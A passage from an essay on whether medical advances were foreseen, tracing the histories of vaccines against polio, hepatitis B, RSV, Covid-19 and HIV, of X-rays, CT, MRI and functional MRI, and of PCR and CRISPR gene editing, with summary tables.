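At the time, most scientists believed that the virus grew only in nerve tissue. This was a serious obstacle, because traces of nerve tissue in a vaccine can cause the immune system to attack the patient's brain and spinal cord. Researchers also had to inject monkeys to detect most strains of the virus, which made experiments slow and expensive.

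John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins removed both obstacles at the Children's Hospital in Boston. They recalled in their Nobel lecture, *The cultivation of the poliomyelitis viruses in tissue culture* (Enders, Robbins and Weller, 1954), that in 1948 they had no immediate intention of working on polio. They had just grown the mumps virus by keeping the same cells alive for a month and changing only the fluid around them, which gave a slow-growing virus time to multiply. For their next project, on chickenpox, they prepared cultures of human embryonic skin and muscle. They had some polio virus stored nearby, and it "suddenly occurred" to them that they had everything they needed to try it as well. The virus multiplied, and fluid from the third round of cultures paralysed monkeys.

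The result surprised them, but they had some reason to try. Polio patients pass enormous quantities of the virus in their faeces, and a growing number of researchers doubted that the nervous system could be making all of it. Sciworthy lists the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity set up to defeat polio, as the funder of the 1949 study. The money came from directed research, but nobody had planned the experiment, and the researchers worked in a laboratory where they were free to follow their interests.

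The team then saw that the virus killed the cells it grew in, and that antibodies against the same type of polio prevented this. A researcher with a microscope could now measure the virus, identify its type or test a patient's blood without using an animal. Weller, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Weller, Thomas (1915- )*, reckoned that one culture tube was now equivalent to one monkey.

From there the foundation could run a conventional programme. A project it paid for had confirmed that polio virus has three types, so a vaccine had to cover all three. Jonas Salk in Pittsburgh grew them in monkey kidney cells, killed them with formaldehyde and found that the mixture raised antibodies in children. About 1.8 million children took part in the 1954 trial. In the areas where researchers assigned children at random, 33 of some 200,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, compared with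 115 of a similar number given a placebo. The US government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Unexpectedly, some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

### Hepatitis B

The hepatitis B vaccine began with Baruch Blumberg's research on inherited differences in blood proteins, which was unrelated to hepatitis. In *Australia Antigen and the Biology of Hepatitis B*, his 1976 Nobel lecture, Blumberg described how he and Anthony Allison reasoned that people who had received many transfusions would make antibodies against donors' proteins that they had not inherited themselves. They placed serum, the liquid part of blood, from these patients and from other people in a gel and let the samples seep towards each other. A line appeared wherever an antibody met its target. They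 found an antibody of this kind after testing 13 patients, and Blumberg kept looking for others.

In 1963 serum from a New York haemophilia patient produced an unusual line with only one of 24 samples, which came from an Aboriginal Australian. Blumberg's group named the substance the Australia antigen. It was rare in healthy Americans but common in people with leukaemia who had received transfusions, so the group guessed that it was linked to susceptibility to leukaemia. If so, it should also be common in people with Down's syndrome, who have a higher risk of the disease. About 30% of those the group tested in one large institution had it.

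The prediction came true, but the reason turned out to be infection. People had seemed either to have the antigen for life or never to have it, as expected of an inherited trait. In 1966, a patient with Down's syndrome tested positive after earlier testing negative. The doctors ran liver tests, because the liver makes many of the proteins in blood, and found that he had developed hepatitis. The following year Barbara Werner, a technician in the laboratory, felt unwell, tested her own blood and found the antigen. She developed hepatitis and recovered.

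The antigen was a protein from the coat of the hepatitis B virus. Other scientists were sceptical at first because many people had already announced a hepatitis virus. But Kazuo Okochi in Tokyo showed that blood containing the antigen passed on the disease. When Philadelphia General Hospital stopped using such blood, the share of transfused patients who got hepatitis fell from 18% to 6%. The 18% figure came from earlier patients, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall.

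The vaccine itself was planned. In 1968 the government, which had funded most of Blumberg's work, asked for practical applications. Carriers have large amounts of spare coat protein in their blood, and Blumberg and Irving Millman proposed separating it from the infectious virus and injecting it as a vaccine. They applied for a patent in October 1969. In a trial among gay men in New York, reported in 1980, a vaccine of this kind gave more than 90% protection. In 1986 manufacturers began making the protein in genetically modified yeast instead.

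Smith (1972), in *The Australia (Hepatitis-associated) Antigen*, called the antigen's discovery a classical example of biomedical serendipity. Blumberg said that he could never have designed the work as a search for the hepatitis B virus, and he took this as a warning against funding only goal-directed research. The history supports his account of his own work, but it is less clear that the virus could only have been found that way. Virologists had searched for years with little success, but in 1968 Alfred Prince, who was looking for signs of hepatitis in blood, described an antigen that proved to be the same one. A directed search might have succeeded within a few years of Blumberg's discovery.

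### RSV

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes lung infections that can kill infants and older people. Scientists identified it in 1956, and ten years later researchers tested a vaccine made much like Salk's, by killing the virus with formaldehyde. The vaccine made the disease worse. About 80% of the vaccinated infants who later caught RSV needed hospital treatment, compared with about 5% in a control group, and two of the vaccinated infants died. This stopped most work on RSV vaccines for decades.

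The explanation involves the F protein, which the virus uses to fuse with a cell. The protein starts in an unstable shape and springs into a stable one as it pulls the two membranes together. According to the review *Structural Vaccinology for Viral Vaccine Design*, most of the antibody activity that blocks the virus comes from antibodies against the first shape, and one of the best places for them to bind exists only on that shape. Killikelly, Kanekiyo and Graham (2016), in *Pre-fusion F is absent on the surface of formalin-inactivated respiratory syncytial virus*, found that the vaccine of the 1960s displayed mostly the second shape. It therefore produced many antibodies that bound to the virus but did little to stop it. This is probably only part of the explanation, since researchers still don't fully understand why the children became so ill, according to the review *All Eyes on the Prefusion-Stabilized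 F Construct*.

Barney Graham's group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to vaccinate people with the first shape, but nobody knew exactly what it looked like. Jason McLellan had joined a neighbouring group to work on HIV, but that group was short of space, so he sat near Graham's and the two men began to collaborate. In 2013 they and their colleagues published the structure of the protein, using an antibody to hold it in its first shape. They then redesigned the protein to keep that shape without the antibody, by adding a chemical bond between two parts that normally move apart and filling hollow spaces inside. The review *Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccines* reports that the redesigned protein, DS-Cav1, raised blocking antibodies against both strains of RSV in its first human trial, and that the response lasted at least 44 weeks.

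Companies built vaccines on the same principle, and in 2023 the FDA approved the first two, from GSK and Pfizer. In its main trial, GSK's vaccine reduced RSV disease of the lower airways by 83% in people aged 60 and over. The aim had not changed since the 1960s, but developers had lacked a picture of the protein. Once they had one, the remaining steps were largely predictable.

### Covid-19

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the working copy of a gene, which cells read to make a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for one viral protein, which they make for a few days, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had this use in mind early on, and in 1993 a French group used mRNA to raise an immune response to influenza in mice.

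Two problems held the method back. Cells treat foreign mRNA as a sign of infection, so it causes inflammation and they make little protein from it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that one natural type of RNA, which carries many small chemical changes, hardly provoked immune cells. In 2005 they reported that they could prevent most of the reaction by replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly altered version. The other problem was that bare mRNA breaks down quickly and rarely gets into cells. Chemists solved it with tiny fat droplets, which they had developed largely to deliver a different kind of RNA drug. Regulators approved the first such drug, for a rare nerve disease, in 2018.

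The choice of protein came from the work on RSV. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape much as RSV's F protein does. Graham, McLellan and others studied the spike of the MERS coronavirus, which had appeared in 2012. In 2017 they reported that they could hold the spike in its initial shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is more rigid.

After scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna and the NIH took two days to choose a vaccine sequence with the same two changes. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. BioNTech and Pfizer also used the altered uridine and the stabilised spike. In their trial of about 43,000 people, eight vaccinated participants fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December. Governments had shortened the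 process by paying for factories and doses before the trials had produced results. That spring, many specialists had thought a forecast of 12 to 18 months was too optimistic, because the fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, took about four years.

Directed development therefore took 11 months, but it drew on about 30 years of work, most of it on other diseases. Other Covid-19 vaccines give some idea of how much each earlier advance mattered. The German company CureVac used mRNA with ordinary uridine, and its vaccine was only 48% effective. This suggests that modifying the uridine mattered, although CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants. Oxford University and AstraZeneca put the gene for the normal, unstabilised spike into a harmless chimpanzee virus instead of using mRNA. Their vaccine was about 70% effective in early results and won British authorisation four weeks after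 Pfizer's. Karikó and Weissman's finding thus enabled the two best-known vaccines, but the world could have had a somewhat less effective one without it.

### HIV

Weissman had originally wanted to use mRNA for a vaccine against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and that vaccine still does not exist. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper issued for the occasion, promised that a vaccine would be ready for clinical testing within two years. According to MIT Technology Review, the science journalist Judith Randal expressed doubts about this in its pages at the time.

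In an interview quoted by National History Day, Heckler later called the forecast "totally incorrect" and said she had got the figure from Robert Gallo, one of the virus's discoverers. That was a little harsh, because the forecast was about testing, and the first American trial began in 1987, only a year or so late. The mistake was to assume that a vaccine would work soon after it was ready for testing.

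Funders were spending close to a billion dollars a year on HIV vaccines by 2007, so lack of money does not explain the failure. The virus is an unusually hard target. It inserts its genes into the patient's own cells, so a vaccine has very little time to act. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that the most exposed parts of the virus's coat act as decoys. These parts vary so much between strains that antibodies against them are of little use, while a layer of sugars hides the parts that stay the same.

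Only one large HIV vaccine trial has given a statistically significant result. In Thailand in 2009, a vaccine appeared to cut infections by 31%, though the result was significant in just one of three analyses. That may be why de Miguel writes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protective efficacy in large trials. A very similar vaccine failed in South Africa in 2020, even though it provoked a stronger immune response overall. Since that failure, researchers have come to suspect the adjuvant, an ingredient added to boost the response, because the version used in South Africa seems to have directed less of the response at the part of the virus that mattered.

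Most current projects aim for broadly neutralising antibodies, which work against many strains and which some people with HIV develop after years of infection. The plan is to give a series of different vaccines, the first to activate rare immune cells that could eventually make such antibodies and the later ones to guide those cells towards making them. *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* (Pandey) reports that about 44% of macaques produced these antibodies in a recent study by Scripps Research and its partners. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine prevents infection to be at least five years away. Such trials have also become harder to design because there are now other very effective ways to prevent HIV, such as lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that US regulators approved for prevention in 2025.

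An HIV vaccine is the clearest case here of an obvious goal that nobody has reached. It may still be possible, since an RSV vaccine seemed similarly out of reach for over 40 years, until researchers could see the right protein.

| Advance | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken cholera vaccine | Immunise against microbes that could be grown | No | Only as a possibility, from early 1879 | Yes |
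| Growing polio virus outside nerve tissue | Grow chickenpox virus, then polio on impulse | Partly, from the work on mumps | Suspected by some | Yes, a vaccine was already wanted |
| Salk's polio vaccine | Prevent polio | Yes, after 1949 | Yes, but not the live virus in some batches | Yes |
| Australia antigen | Find inherited differences in blood | No | No | No |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Prevent hepatitis B | Yes, from 1969 | Yes | Yes |
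| RSV vaccines | Prevent RSV disease | Not in the 1960s, mostly after 2013 | Yes by then, but not the harm in the 1960s | Yes |
| Covid-19 mRNA vaccines | Prevent Covid-19 | Yes, from work on other diseases | Yes, but sooner than many experts expected | Yes |
| HIV vaccine | Prevent HIV infection | No working route yet | No, trials have mostly failed | Yes, but not achieved |

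## Medical imaging: X-rays, CT and MRI

X-ray crystallography, which determines a molecule's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, provided the picture of the RSV protein that vaccine developers had lacked. Wilhelm Röntgen had no medical purpose when he discovered X-rays in 1895, but doctors were using them within weeks. Two later techniques, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), had a medical purpose almost from the start. CT calculates cross-sections of the body from X-ray measurements, while MRI uses magnets and radio waves instead of X-rays.

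### X-rays

In the 1890s many physicists were passing electricity through glass tubes with nearly all the air pumped out. This produced cathode rays, later found to be streams of electrons, which made the glass glow where they hit it. Philipp Lenard had let the rays out through a thin metal window and found that they faded within a few centimetres of air. Röntgen, a professor at Würzburg in Bavaria, began studying the rays in October 1895.

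On 8 November Röntgen wrapped a tube in black card and darkened the room. When he ran the tube, a nearby piece of paper coated with a fluorescent chemical lit up. In *On a New Kind of Rays*, he reported that the coated paper still glowed two metres from the tube, much too far for cathode rays to reach.

Röntgen spent the next seven weeks testing the new rays. They went through a thousand-page book, two packs of cards and thick blocks of wood, but 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped nearly all of them. When he held his hand in front of the screen, he saw the shadow of the bones. Magnets bend cathode rays but did not bend the new rays. When he used a magnet to move the spot where the cathode rays hit the glass, the new rays came from the new spot, which showed that the cathode rays were producing them there. He also recorded the effects on photographic plates, in case his eyes were deceiving him.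 He guessed that the rays were lengthwise vibrations in the ether, but they are light of very short wavelength.

Röntgen told his first audience that he had found "by accident" that the rays passed through black paper. His biographer Glasser (1931), in *W. C. Roentgen and the Discovery of the Roentgen Rays*, rejects the idea that the discovery was accidental, because Röntgen was a skilled physicist on the lookout for new phenomena. Glasser accepts only that Röntgen glanced at the screen by chance. Röntgen left orders to burn his laboratory papers, according to Marsden (2015) in *The first X-ray photograph*, so the records that might settle this are gone. The dispute matters little to the question of foresight, because nobody had described rays that would show a living person's bones.

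Others had come close with the same equipment. On 22 February 1890 the physicist Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings were photographing sparks in Philadelphia. Scientific American recounts that Goodspeed then brought out vacuum tubes to amuse Jennings while photographic plates still lay on the table. The next day Jennings found two unexplained disks on one plate and threw it aside. Goodspeed remembered it only after Röntgen's announcement, according to Penn Today. Glasser names Lenard and William Crookes among those who had made similar observations and forgotten them. With so many of these tubes in use, somebody else would probably have discovered X-rays within a few years if Röntgen had not.

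Röntgen handed in his paper on 28 December 1895. On 6 January 1896 a neurologist discussed the rays at a medical meeting in Berlin, and the *Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal* carried the news on 11 January. In early February Edwin Frost, an astronomer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, X-rayed a schoolboy's broken wrist for his brother Gilman, a doctor. Glasser collected more than a thousand scientific articles on X-rays from 1896. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity that same year while following up Röntgen's discovery.

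Anyone who saw an X-ray picture of a hand could guess that surgeons would find such pictures useful. But a surgeon at Röntgen's lecture in January 1896 doubted that the method would be much use for internal disorders. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, experts who wrote about the rays for *Century Magazine* expected them to help surgeons but did not foresee that the rays would cause cancer.

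### CT

An ordinary X-ray flattens the body into a single image, so bone can hide whatever is in front of or behind it. It also barely distinguishes one soft tissue from another. The skull showed up well, but the brain looked like "a grey, undifferentiated fog" (Pietzsch, *Speed read*). CT avoids both problems by sending narrow beams through a thin slice of the body from many directions and calculating how much each point in the slice absorbs.

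If a beam enters with intensity *I*₀ and leaves with intensity *I*, the logarithm of *I*₀/*I* equals the sum of the absorption along its path. Each measurement therefore gives a sum, and the task is to find the separate values. Suppose a slice has only four squares, with unknown values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and that beams along the rows and columns give these sums:

| | Left | Right | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
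| Top | *a* | *b* | 6 |
| Bottom | *c* | *d* | 7 |
| Column sum | 8 | 5 | |

These four sums don't determine the values, because 5, 1, 3 and 4 fit them, but so do 4, 2, 4 and 3. Beams along the diagonals show which set is correct. Suppose they give *a* + *d* = 9 and *b* + *c* = 4. Adding the top row to the left column gives 2*a* + *b* + *c* = 14, so 2*a* = 10 and *a* = 5. The other values must then be *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *d* = 4.

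Solving equations one by one is slow for a large grid. *Computed tomography turns 50* (Boone and McCollough, 2021) describes the usual method, back projection, in which a computer adds each measured sum to every square that the beam crossed. Square *a* lies on beams with sums of 6, 8 and 9, so it gets 23. The others get 15, 19 and 21. The square that absorbs most has the highest total, but the picture is blurred because each total also includes the other squares. In this small grid, each total is twice the square's own value plus 13, the sum of the whole slice, so subtracting 13 and halving the result gives 5, 1, 3 and 4 again. For real scans, the computer applies a mathematical filter to the measurements before back projection to remove the blur.

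The Austrian mathematician Johann Radon had solved the general problem in 1917, but hardly anyone who needed the solution knew of it. Several people later worked it out again, including Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town. In 1956 he was supervising radioactive materials part-time at a hospital, where he saw staff plan radiotherapy as if the body were uniform. He wanted a map of how much radiation each part absorbed, and soon realised that it would also help with diagnosis. He published a method in 1963 and 1964, with a test on a disc of aluminium and plastic. In *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalls "virtually no response" and says the most interesting request for a copy came from a Swiss centre for avalanche research. Cormack learned of Radon's work only in the early 1970s, along with solutions that others had found for problems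 in statistics and radio astronomy.

Godfrey Hounsfield knew of neither man's work when he started. He was an engineer at EMI, a British electronics and music company, where he had led the design of a computer. According to *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021), he wondered in 1967 whether he could calculate the contents of a closed box from readings taken through it. He tried the idea by hand on a three-by-three grid, using row, column and diagonal sums. In October 1968, before he had made any images, he sent the British health department a proposal in which he described the slices, predicted that the method would detect differences in absorption of less than 1%, and suggested using it to find tumours.

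Hounsfield's first machine moved a gamma-ray source along the bed of an old lathe and took nine days to scan an object. Switching to an X-ray tube cut this to nine hours. The first human brain he scanned came out clearly, but the preservative had exaggerated the differences between tissues. He checked the result on fresh bullocks' brains, which showed less contrast but still plenty of detail. He also scanned parts of pigs, which decayed during the scans and filled with gas bubbles. In *Computed Medical Imaging* (1979), Hounsfield recalls that he was still very worried that tumours might not show up at all.

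Many specialists doubted that CT would be useful. A group at Siemens began work on the same idea in 1967 but gave it up, because a picture as sharp as X-ray film would have needed more computing power than anyone had. The radiologists Hounsfield consulted in 1970 objected that the images would be less sharp than film and more expensive. They were right about the sharpness, but being able to tell soft tissues apart mattered more.

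On 1 October 1971 the radiologist James Ambrose scanned a woman with a suspected brain tumour. The image showed the tumour, and surgeons removed it. Hounsfield dated this scan to 1972 in his lecture. The scanner took 14,400 measurements in about four and a half minutes to make an image 80 pixels across. Because the first images depended on a distant mainframe computer, one early estimate put the world market at 12 machines. Small, cheap computers, which other firms had developed for other customers, removed the need for a mainframe. By 2021, according to Boone and McCollough, Americans were having more than 90 million CT scans a year.

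### MRI

MRI began as a way to study atomic nuclei. Isidor Rabi detected nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in beams of molecules in 1937, and Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell separately found it in liquids and solids in 1946, according to King's College London's *The History of NMR*. A hydrogen nucleus behaves like a tiny spinning magnet, and in a magnetic field it wobbles 42.6 million times a second for each tesla of field strength. A radio pulse at that frequency makes the nuclei wobble in step, and they then give off a faint radio signal. The relaxation time T1 describes how quickly the nuclei line up with the field again, and the relaxation time T2 describes how quickly they fall out of step.

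In a uniform field, water anywhere in the body produces the same frequency, so the frequency cannot be used to locate the source of a signal. A field gradient makes the frequency depend on position, because the field grows steadily stronger from one side to the other. If the field rises by 10 millitesla per metre, it differs by 1 millitesla between two points 10 centimetres apart along the gradient, and their frequencies differ by about 42,600 cycles a second. A computer separates the combined signal into its frequencies, and the strength at each frequency shows how much water lies at the corresponding position along the gradient. This gives one set of sums, like those from a row of parallel X-ray beams, and turning the gradient gives the sets for other directions.

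The medical use of NMR grew out of a dispute in biology. In the 1960s some scientists thought that water was more ordered inside cells than in a test tube, and they used NMR to test the idea. Chang (2024), in *A new understanding on the history of developing MRI for cancer detection*, calls what followed "a kind of serendipity". His group found longer relaxation times in the muscles of newborn rats than in mature ones. Since cancer cells also lose some features of mature cells, tumours might differ from healthy tissue in the same way. Raymond Damadian, a New York doctor who knew of this work, tested rat tumours and reported in 1971 that their relaxation times were longer. Donald Hollis's team at Johns Hopkins University confirmed the general pattern but found a lung tumour whose T1 relaxation time was nearly the same as that of the healthy tissue beside it.

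In September 1971 the chemist Paul Lauterbur watched one of Hollis's colleagues test tissue from freshly killed rats. In *All Science Is Interdisciplinary*, Lauterbur (2003) remembers finding the dissection distasteful and thinking that the measurements would be useful if they could be made from outside a living body. Over dinner that evening he thought of using magnetic field gradients. He knew nothing of CT or Radon's work, so he tested the calculation with pencil and paper on four-by-four grids, much as Hounsfield had done. His first image showed two thin tubes of water. *Nature* rejected his paper, then accepted it after he added references to cancer and other practical topics. His university's patent agent turned the invention down because it did not expect to earn back the cost of applying for a patent.

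In 1972 Peter Mansfield, a physicist at Nottingham, wanted to use gradients to see how atoms are arranged in crystals. The signals were too blurred for that, so he made one-dimensional images of stacked camphor plates instead. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he heard of Lauterbur's work the following year and later turned to biological specimens. *Snap-Shot MRI* (Mansfield, 2003) describes his two main contributions, which were a way to excite the nuclei in a single thin slice and, in 1977, echo-planar imaging. Echo-planar imaging switches the gradients so fast that one radio pulse can provide a whole image. It cut the time per image from 10 minutes or more to as little as a fiftieth of a second.

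Lauterbur and Mansfield shared a Nobel Prize in 2003, and Damadian protested publicly at being left out. He had applied in 1972 for a patent on detecting cancer with NMR, and *Timeline of MRI*, published by Fonar, the company he founded, dates his first proposal for a body scanner to 1969. But King's College London notes that his patent did not specify exactly how the machine would work or whether it could produce images. His group made an image of a human chest in 1977, using its own method. Chang thinks the usual history gives too little credit to the relaxation measurements. Some of those measurements were his, so he has a stake in the question, but his technical argument is good. The first MRI images mostly showed water content and were much less clear than CT. They became far more useful in the early 1980s, when scanners began to map relaxation times as well. Damadian therefore foresaw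 the use, though his hope of identifying cancer from relaxation times alone proved too optimistic. Lauterbur found a practical way to achieve it.

### Functional MRI

Some scholars argue that new tools trigger most unexpected discoveries, and MRI soon provided an example. In 1990 Seiji Ogawa and colleagues at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey were scanning the brains of rats in an unusually strong magnetic field. They saw dark lines along the blood vessels, and the lines changed when they altered the gas the animals breathed. Linus Pauling and Charles Coryell had shown in 1936 that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. This magnetism disturbs the field nearby and makes the MRI signal fade faster.

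Ogawa's group suggested that the effect could help to map brain activity, and in 1992 several American teams did this in people. When volunteers looked at flashing lights, the signal from the part of the brain that handles vision became stronger. This happens because the body sends active brain cells more fresh blood than they need, so the amount of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls even though the cells are using oxygen. The method, functional MRI, therefore measures a change in the blood that follows the cells' activity by a few seconds. Mansfield's echo-planar imaging had made scanners fast enough to record this change.

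The effect was partly foreseeable. In 1982, Keith Thulborn and colleagues at Oxford had measured how oxygen changes the NMR signal of blood samples. Brain researchers already wanted a way to map activity without the radioactive tracer injections that the main existing method required.

### Planned instruments, borrowed physics

Hounsfield's work from 1968 was engineering towards a known aim, and so was most work on MRI after 1972. But a government programme set up in 1890 to see inside the living body would have had little reason to fund research on cathode rays, and in 1930 it would have had as little reason to fund research on the magnetism of nuclei. Lauterbur similarly said, in a lecture quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Magnetic resonance imaging*, that medical needs stimulated the development of MRI, but that it rested on the knowledge and instruments of physicists, chemists, mathematicians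 and engineers.

| Advance | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Study cathode rays | No | No | No, but obvious once people saw a picture |
| CT | Map absorption inside the body | Yes, from the 1960s | Mostly, but not whether tumours would show | Yes, by its inventors, though many radiologists doubted it |
| NMR | Measure the magnetism of nuclei | Yes | Yes | Not in medicine |
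| MRI | Measure NMR from outside the body | Not before Lauterbur's idea in 1971 | Mostly, after that | Yes, by 1972 at the latest |
| Functional MRI | Study animal brains in a strong field | No | Partly, from tests on blood | Yes, from 1990, and the need was known |

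## Heat-stable enzymes and CRISPR: uses nobody had in view

Physicists studying cathode rays and atomic nuclei unintentionally produced tools for doctors. Biologists have done the same by studying lizard venom and bacteria from hot springs and yoghurt. Defenders of basic research often cite these cases because the original work looks so remote from medicine.

### Copying DNA

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to study. The mixture contains the sample, the building blocks of DNA, an enzyme called DNA polymerase that joins them together, and primers. Primers are short pieces of synthetic DNA that match the two ends of the chosen stretch. Each cycle has three steps:

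1. Heat the mixture to about 95°C, which separates the two strands of the DNA.
2. Cool it, so that a primer sticks to each strand.
3. Let the polymerase extend each primer along its strand, which turns one double strand into two.

The next cycle copies the copies as well, so *n* cycles turn one molecule into 2^*n*. Ten cycles give 1,024 molecules, 20 give about a million and 30 give about 1.07 billion. Real reactions yield less. If each cycle copies only 80% of the strands, 30 cycles give 1.8^30, or about 45.5 million.

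Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction while driving to his cabin one night in April 1983. Mullis (1993), in *The Polymerase Chain Reaction*, recalls that he was planning a test for single-letter changes in genes. He later realised that the test could never have worked on human DNA. While working out how to stop stray DNA building blocks from spoiling the test, he saw that one of his remedies would double the signal, and that he could repeat the doubling. His colleagues were unimpressed, although he writes that there was "not a single unknown in the scheme".

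Kjell Kleppe and colleagues in Gobind Khorana's laboratory had come close to PCR in 1971, when they described copying DNA with two primers and repeating the cycle with fresh enzyme. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont used Khorana's work to challenge the PCR patents. According to Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, the patents survived, partly because the earlier papers had not mentioned exponential copying. Even so, most of the method had been published 12 years before Mullis's drive. Primers were laborious to make in 1971, but by 1983 the machines in Mullis's laboratory were making more than Cetus could use. He liked the idea of a second primer partly because it would use up some of the surplus.

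### An enzyme from a hot spring

Cetus first used a polymerase from *E. coli*. The heating step destroyed it, so somebody had to add more after every cycle. The enzyme also worked best at 37°C, and at that temperature the primers stuck to sequences that matched them only partly, so the reaction copied a lot of the wrong DNA. The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* quotes Henry Erlich of the Cetus team on this problem.

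The replacement came from a bacterium that Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze had found in Yellowstone National Park in 1966. Brock wanted a simple place to study the ecology of microbes. *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile* (Brock and Freeze, 1969) reported that the bacterium grew best at 70°C and could still grow at 79°C. According to *Decades on, bacterium's discovery feted as paragon of basic science* (Devitt, 2013), Brock and Freeze put samples in a public culture collection, where Cetus later found the bacterium. By then, groups in Cincinnati and Moscow had isolated its polymerase for reasons unconnected with PCR.

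Brock told Devitt that he would not have predicted the outcome, and his writing from the time is better evidence of this than his memory. In October 1985, the month Cetus first presented PCR in public, Brock (1985), in *Life at High Temperatures*, reviewed possible uses for heat-loving microbes, including making alcohol for fuel, processing starch, extracting metals from ore and treating sewage. He listed *Thermus aquaticus* only as a source of pigments. He was almost sure that something valuable would come of these organisms, and he knew that industry wanted heat-stable enzymes, but he did not mention copying DNA.

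Scientists at Cetus, by contrast, went looking for a polymerase that could survive the heating. They tested several heat-loving species, chose *Thermus aquaticus*, and purified its polymerase, known as Taq, in three weeks of overtime. Because Taq survived the heating, a machine could run the whole reaction just by changing the temperature. Taq also worked at about 70°C, where primers stick only to close matches. *Primer-directed enzymatic amplification of DNA with a thermostable DNA polymerase* (1988) reports copying single human genes more than ten million times. This use of the bacterium surprised the people who had discovered it.

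### From odd repeats to gene editing

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan were studying an *E. coli* gene that affects an enzyme when they noticed an odd pattern beside it, in which the same short sequence appeared five times, separated by unrelated stretches of 32 DNA letters. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, explain that nobody could realistically have guessed the pattern's function then, because databases contained too few sequences from viruses and other mobile DNA.

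Francisco Mojica, in Alicante, found similar repeats, later named CRISPR, in a salt-loving microbe and spent a decade studying them. Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* describes how in August 2003 Mojica compared about 4,500 of the stretches between repeats, called spacers, with all known DNA sequences. An earlier search had found nothing, but the databases had since grown, and this time 88 spacers resembled known sequences. Two thirds of those matched viruses or other DNA that invades microbes. One matched a virus that the bacterium carrying the spacer was known to resist. Mojica concluded that the repeats belonged to an immune system that keeps a record of past infections. Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it in 2005.

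Viruses were killing the bacteria that the Danish company Danisco sold for making yoghurt and cheese. The company's scientists infected one of these bacteria, *Streptococcus thermophilus*, with two viruses and found that the survivors had copied pieces of viral DNA into new spacers. When the scientists removed the spacers, the bacteria lost their resistance, as the science writer Zimmer recounts. The resistance also depended on a gene called cas9. Danisco's team published the results in 2007.

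A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA, and pointed out that it could be very useful if it worked outside microbes. In 2012 two groups, one led by Virginijus Siksnys and the other by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, showed they could direct the Cas9 protein to a DNA sequence of their choice. Cas9 carries a piece of RNA with about 20 letters that match the target, and cuts both strands of the DNA there. In January 2013 Feng Zhang and George Church separately reported using Cas9 to edit human cells. When the cell repairs the cut, it often leaves a small error that disables the gene. Scientists can also supply a template with a new sequence for the cell to copy.

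Lander directed the Broad Institute, where Zhang worked, while it was fighting a patent dispute over CRISPR. Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* asks whether Lander's history was self-interested. That question matters most for how he divides the credit for the last steps, and the dates of the papers are not in doubt.

Biologists had wanted to edit genes long before CRISPR. By the mid-1990s they knew that cutting DNA at the right place made it much easier to change, so they needed an enzyme that would cut where they chose. They first joined a cutting enzyme to zinc fingers, protein parts that recognise short DNA sequences. In 2005 the company Sangamo used these zinc-finger nucleases to correct a disease mutation in human cells. TALENs, which use DNA-binding proteins from a plant pathogen, followed after 2009 and were easier to design. Both methods require a new protein for every target,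 whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA. The surprise was that the better tool came from bacterial immunity. Even in September 2012 some experts doubted that CRISPR would work in human cells.

### Treatments up to 2026

The first approved CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, is for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, beta thalassaemia. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, and technicians edit them so that the cells make the form of haemoglobin that babies have before birth. Doctors return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023 for patients aged 12 and over, and lowered the minimum age to five in autumn 2026 (Bone, 2026, *MHRA extends approval for gene-editing therapy*). The FDA approved it in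 December 2023, also from the age of 12, and extended this in July 2026 to children as young as two (FDA, 2023, 2026).

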